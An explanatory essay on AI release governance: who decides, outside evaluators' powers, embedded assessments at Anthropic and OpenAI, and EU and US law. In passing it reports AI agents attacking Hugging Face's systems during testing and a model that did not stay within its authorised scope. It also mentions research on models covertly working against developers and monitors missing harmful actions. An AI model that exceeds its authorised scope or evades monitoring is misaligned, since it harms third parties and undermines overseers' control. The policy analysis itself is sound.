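In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided how to test its agents, and Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision, had its systems broken into. The courts have yet to settle who is liable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders bear the risks of frontier AI but have little ability to scrutinise or contest the decisions behind them.

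A developer may decide differently when others bear part of the risk. Suppose engineers have repaired a serious flaw but nobody has retested it. A retest would take three days, and each day of delay costs the developer $10 million. There is a 10 per cent chance that the repair has failed, in which case the flaw would cause $1 billion of harm. Waiting costs $30 million and avoids an expected $100 million of harm, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, through damages and lost customers, waiting saves it $20 million. A developer that counted only its own costs would release the model without the retest.

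Greater legal liability would make the developer bear more of the harm and bring its interests closer to everyone else's. Liability works less well for harms so large that the developer could not pay for them, or so hard to trace that nobody could prove which model caused them.

### Who decides at the three developers

Under the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the decision is made within the company, but some frameworks specify the decision-makers more precisely than others.

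| Policy | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Internal teams, with some outside advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learned of key decisions before the company went ahead |
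| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Safety staff | "Appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |

A board committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has the clearest power to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes safety and security as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept full control after the restructuring. It argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack.

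Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' frameworks and often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive specifically responsible for risk, three other companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. In other high-risk industries, such roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

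None of the three frameworks gives an outside evaluator a veto. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and that OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible". The developer can therefore decide whether an outside evaluation happens. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards, which makes the evaluator an adviser.

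An adviser can still influence a release by persuading the developer or by threatening to publish an embarrassing conclusion. But developers have released models while outside evaluations were unfinished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the UK's AISI had not verified the final safeguards.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

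Developers also decide whether their own thresholds apply, and outside evaluators may read the same policy differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

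Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her interpretation has no formal effect because Anthropic itself applies the policy.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

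Outsiders have limited means of judging for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions also give the company with the most to lose from a finding control over much of the evidence for it.

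### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if less careful rivals carry on. That company could lose its influence over the industry and the advanced models it needs for safety research. The case against the change is that every company can reason the same way. Stelling and colleagues had already found several frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

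The change also gives open findings less weight. Under the earlier pledge, Anthropic had a reason to stop if nobody could show that its safeguards were adequate. Now it may continue even after a confirmed finding that they are inadequate, if a rival is close behind. An outside evaluator can test Anthropic's safeguards but usually cannot measure its lead, because rivals keep their newest models private.

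In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. If companies agreed and could check on one another, Anthropic would have less reason to continue with inadequate safeguards. Without such an agreement, its decision whether to continue depends partly on what its competitors do.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a refused risk

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to risk releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released the original Astra with extra safeguards, despite rating it Critical in cybersecurity.

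The two models posed different problems. Filters and restricted access can limit what users get a dangerous model to do. They help less if the model itself goes beyond its instructions, because a harmless request from an ordinary user might trigger the behaviour.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes cancel a planned release because of its own test results, but not how OpenAI would respond if an outside evaluator raised the same concern and its staff disagreed. Cancelling a release also protects customers more than third parties. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and most of them ran on a model it had never released. Anyone who cancels a release to avoid a risk therefore also has to decide whether staff may keep using the model.

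### Where an evaluator can take a concern

An evaluator who thinks a developer is mishandling a serious finding may want to take it to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for doing so.

If there is no formal route, the evaluator reports the finding and the developer handles it through its usual processes. This is the easiest arrangement to agree on. METR's public account of its March 2026 work at Anthropic describes no formal route, and the company still acted quickly on some serious findings. But nothing ensures that a finding reaches senior staff, and the evaluator has no recourse if the response is poor.

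A developer can instead make a senior safety executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. This prevents a concern from staying within the team whose work the evaluator has criticised. However, the executive works for the company and may have reasons to play down bad news. Even an executive determined to fix the problem may lack the authority to insist on an expensive repair.

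An evaluator could also take a concern to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which may be able to overrule or pressure management. This works only if the body is independent enough to disagree with management and has the power to compel action. The two sides also have to define which concerns are serious enough to escalate, and Charnock and colleagues leave those criteria for others to work out.

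In exceptional cases, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report. Officials may be able to investigate or require a fix when the company disputes the finding. But developers may be less willing to host evaluators who can report them, and can refuse to host them as long as assessments are voluntary.

Charnock and colleagues recommend using the executive, the oversight body and the government in that order. For the invented monitoring system that missed harmful actions, an agreement might say that:

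- the safety executive hears of any high-severity finding within one day
- the board committee hears of it if no repair has passed a retest within 30 days
- the government hears of it if the agents could cause serious harm soon and the company keeps running them

With fixed deadlines, the evaluator would not have to argue each time that a concern is serious enough, and the company would have a clear chance to fix the problem itself.

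People who raise concerns may also need protection. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. Developers' staff could face similar retaliation for talking to evaluators.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. Balesni also said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may hear about fewer problems, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

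### The first embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Both had announced arrangements by mid-November, but the terms differ considerably.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

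These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's review of Anthropic's R&D case earlier in the year, when Anthropic could veto publication. They are also narrower than the redaction rights in the November assessment, which was separate from the embedded programme and began before it.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators with different rights. METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so a serious finding from one of them could remain private.

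Payment is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, for an embedded evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that could lose a larger contract with the company may find it harder to press for a costly delay.

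In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must approve most contact with staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
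| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

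Under this arrangement, a finding could stay open without readers knowing what it was about. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system often fails, but Apollo cannot see the relevant logs and OpenAI will not confirm the claim. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm a claim, but not what the claim was.

Critics say the programme falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones'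 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the gap most relevant to open findings, because an evaluator could show that a model has a flaw without learning whether anyone considered it before release. A second Transluce assessment may come closer to checking this. OpenAI and Transluce plan for it to run about eight weeks in early 2027 and to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

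OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before they become public, which is one of the seven principles it published for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if publication would help attackers, but customers and third parties remain exposed in the meantime without knowing that they may need to protect themselves.

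Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in a voluntary White House accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the same date. The reported terms do not let the auditor delay a release.

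### What the law assigns

In the EU, the developer makes the first decision and the European Commission can intervene later. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define in advance how they will judge this and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards, including the possibility that evaluators missed some of what the model can do.

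This is the closest the Code comes to a rule for open findings. An untested repair should increase the margin, and if the margin is no longer large enough, the company should not proceed until it has reduced the risk. But the company chooses the size of the margin, and the Code does not require it to close each finding before release. The Code also requires signatories to make specific senior managers responsible for particular risks.

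Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a possible risk. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

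American states rely more on publication and audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a framework permits release whenever management considers the risk "acceptable", a regulator would struggle to prove that releasing a model with an open finding violated it.

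SB 53 also protects developers' own employees who work on serious risks and report them to the authorities. It does not cover outside evaluators, who would have to rely on other laws or on the terms of their contracts.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe in a public framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Its annual audits check only whether developers comply with the law. An auditor could find that a company followed its procedures even though it released a model with a serious open finding. The audit would still be useful if the company had promised not to release a model with such a finding.

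New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on terms that brought it closer to California's law. Those terms require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The June version would have given an unresolved finding more legal weight, because a court could have asked whether releasing the model despite the finding was unreasonable.

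Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt more directly with outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private organisations overseen by the state certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have shifted some of the cost of a mistaken certificate from the developer to the people harmed. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This would have made auditors easier to hold to account, but registration alone doesn't determine who pays when an auditor misses a flaw.

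None of these rules fully covers evaluators' liability. A developer might sue an evaluator over how it tested a system or what it published, and another company might sue if a test accidentally damaged its systems. The EU Code asks signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who study released models in good faith and follow certain conditions. Charnock and colleagues propose that contracts for embedded assessments include a similar promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. That promise would bind only the developer, so another company could still sue.

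Someone harmed by a model might sue an evaluator that had wrongly described it as safe. General contract and negligence law would probably decide the case, and much would depend on what the evaluator had claimed. If the evaluator had qualified its conclusion by stating that a repair was untested, readers would have less reason to rely on that conclusion than on a general statement that the model is safe.

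Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as it does not create a "liability gap". If a certificate protected the developer and another rule protected the auditor, an injured person might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, since an exclusion could leave a company or its customers to pay for harm they thought was insured.

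### Should a serious open finding block release?

Supporters of a blocking rule can argue that the developer gains most from an early release, while customers and third parties may suffer much of the harm without knowing that the finding exists. The rule would also encourage early testing and quick repairs, because a developer that left outside evaluation until the last week would risk missing its release date. Blocking matters most when a mistake is permanent. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

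Opponents can reply that almost every evaluation leaves some questions open. Suppose a release has 40 open findings, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being both real and serious. The chance that at least one is real and serious is then 87 per cent. A rule that blocked release for any possible danger would block nearly every model, including many safer than those already in use.

Delaying a release can also harm the public. Defenders may need the new model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and users may stay on an older model with worse safeguards. Blocking release also doesn't restrict internal use, and evaluators might face pressure to leave awkward findings out of their reports if each one could cost a developer millions. Developers might respond by inviting fewer outside evaluators or narrowing what they may test. This last objection is weaker where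 the law requires outside evaluation, because developers would find it harder to avoid the rule by turning evaluators away.

Much of the disagreement depends on how long the missing work would take. In the earlier example, a three-day retest cost $30 million and avoided $100 million of expected harm. A 180-day laboratory study would cost $1.8 billion in delay. With the same 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, waiting would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded $18 billion. Some possible harms from biological weapons or cyberattacks are that large, so a long delay can be justified, but it needs a much stronger case than a short one.

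A sensible rule would block release automatically only when a finding is severe, the evidence for it is credible, and someone can do the missing test quickly. An untested repair to an important safeguard would usually qualify. When the test would take months, the developer could release the model without the affected ability, limit access to vetted users, or apply the safeguards the model would need if the danger were real. If none of these would reduce the risk enough, the developer should delay the release.

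Someone also has to decide which findings meet those conditions. A permanent veto for the evaluator would give a great deal of power to a small organisation that may itself be wrong. Leaving the decision to the managers responsible for the launch would preserve the conflict of interest. As a compromise, the evaluator could request a short, fixed delay, and an independent committee would have to decide and publish its reasons before the delay ended. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, so the company could adopt this by giving its outside assessors the right to bring a finding directly to the committee.
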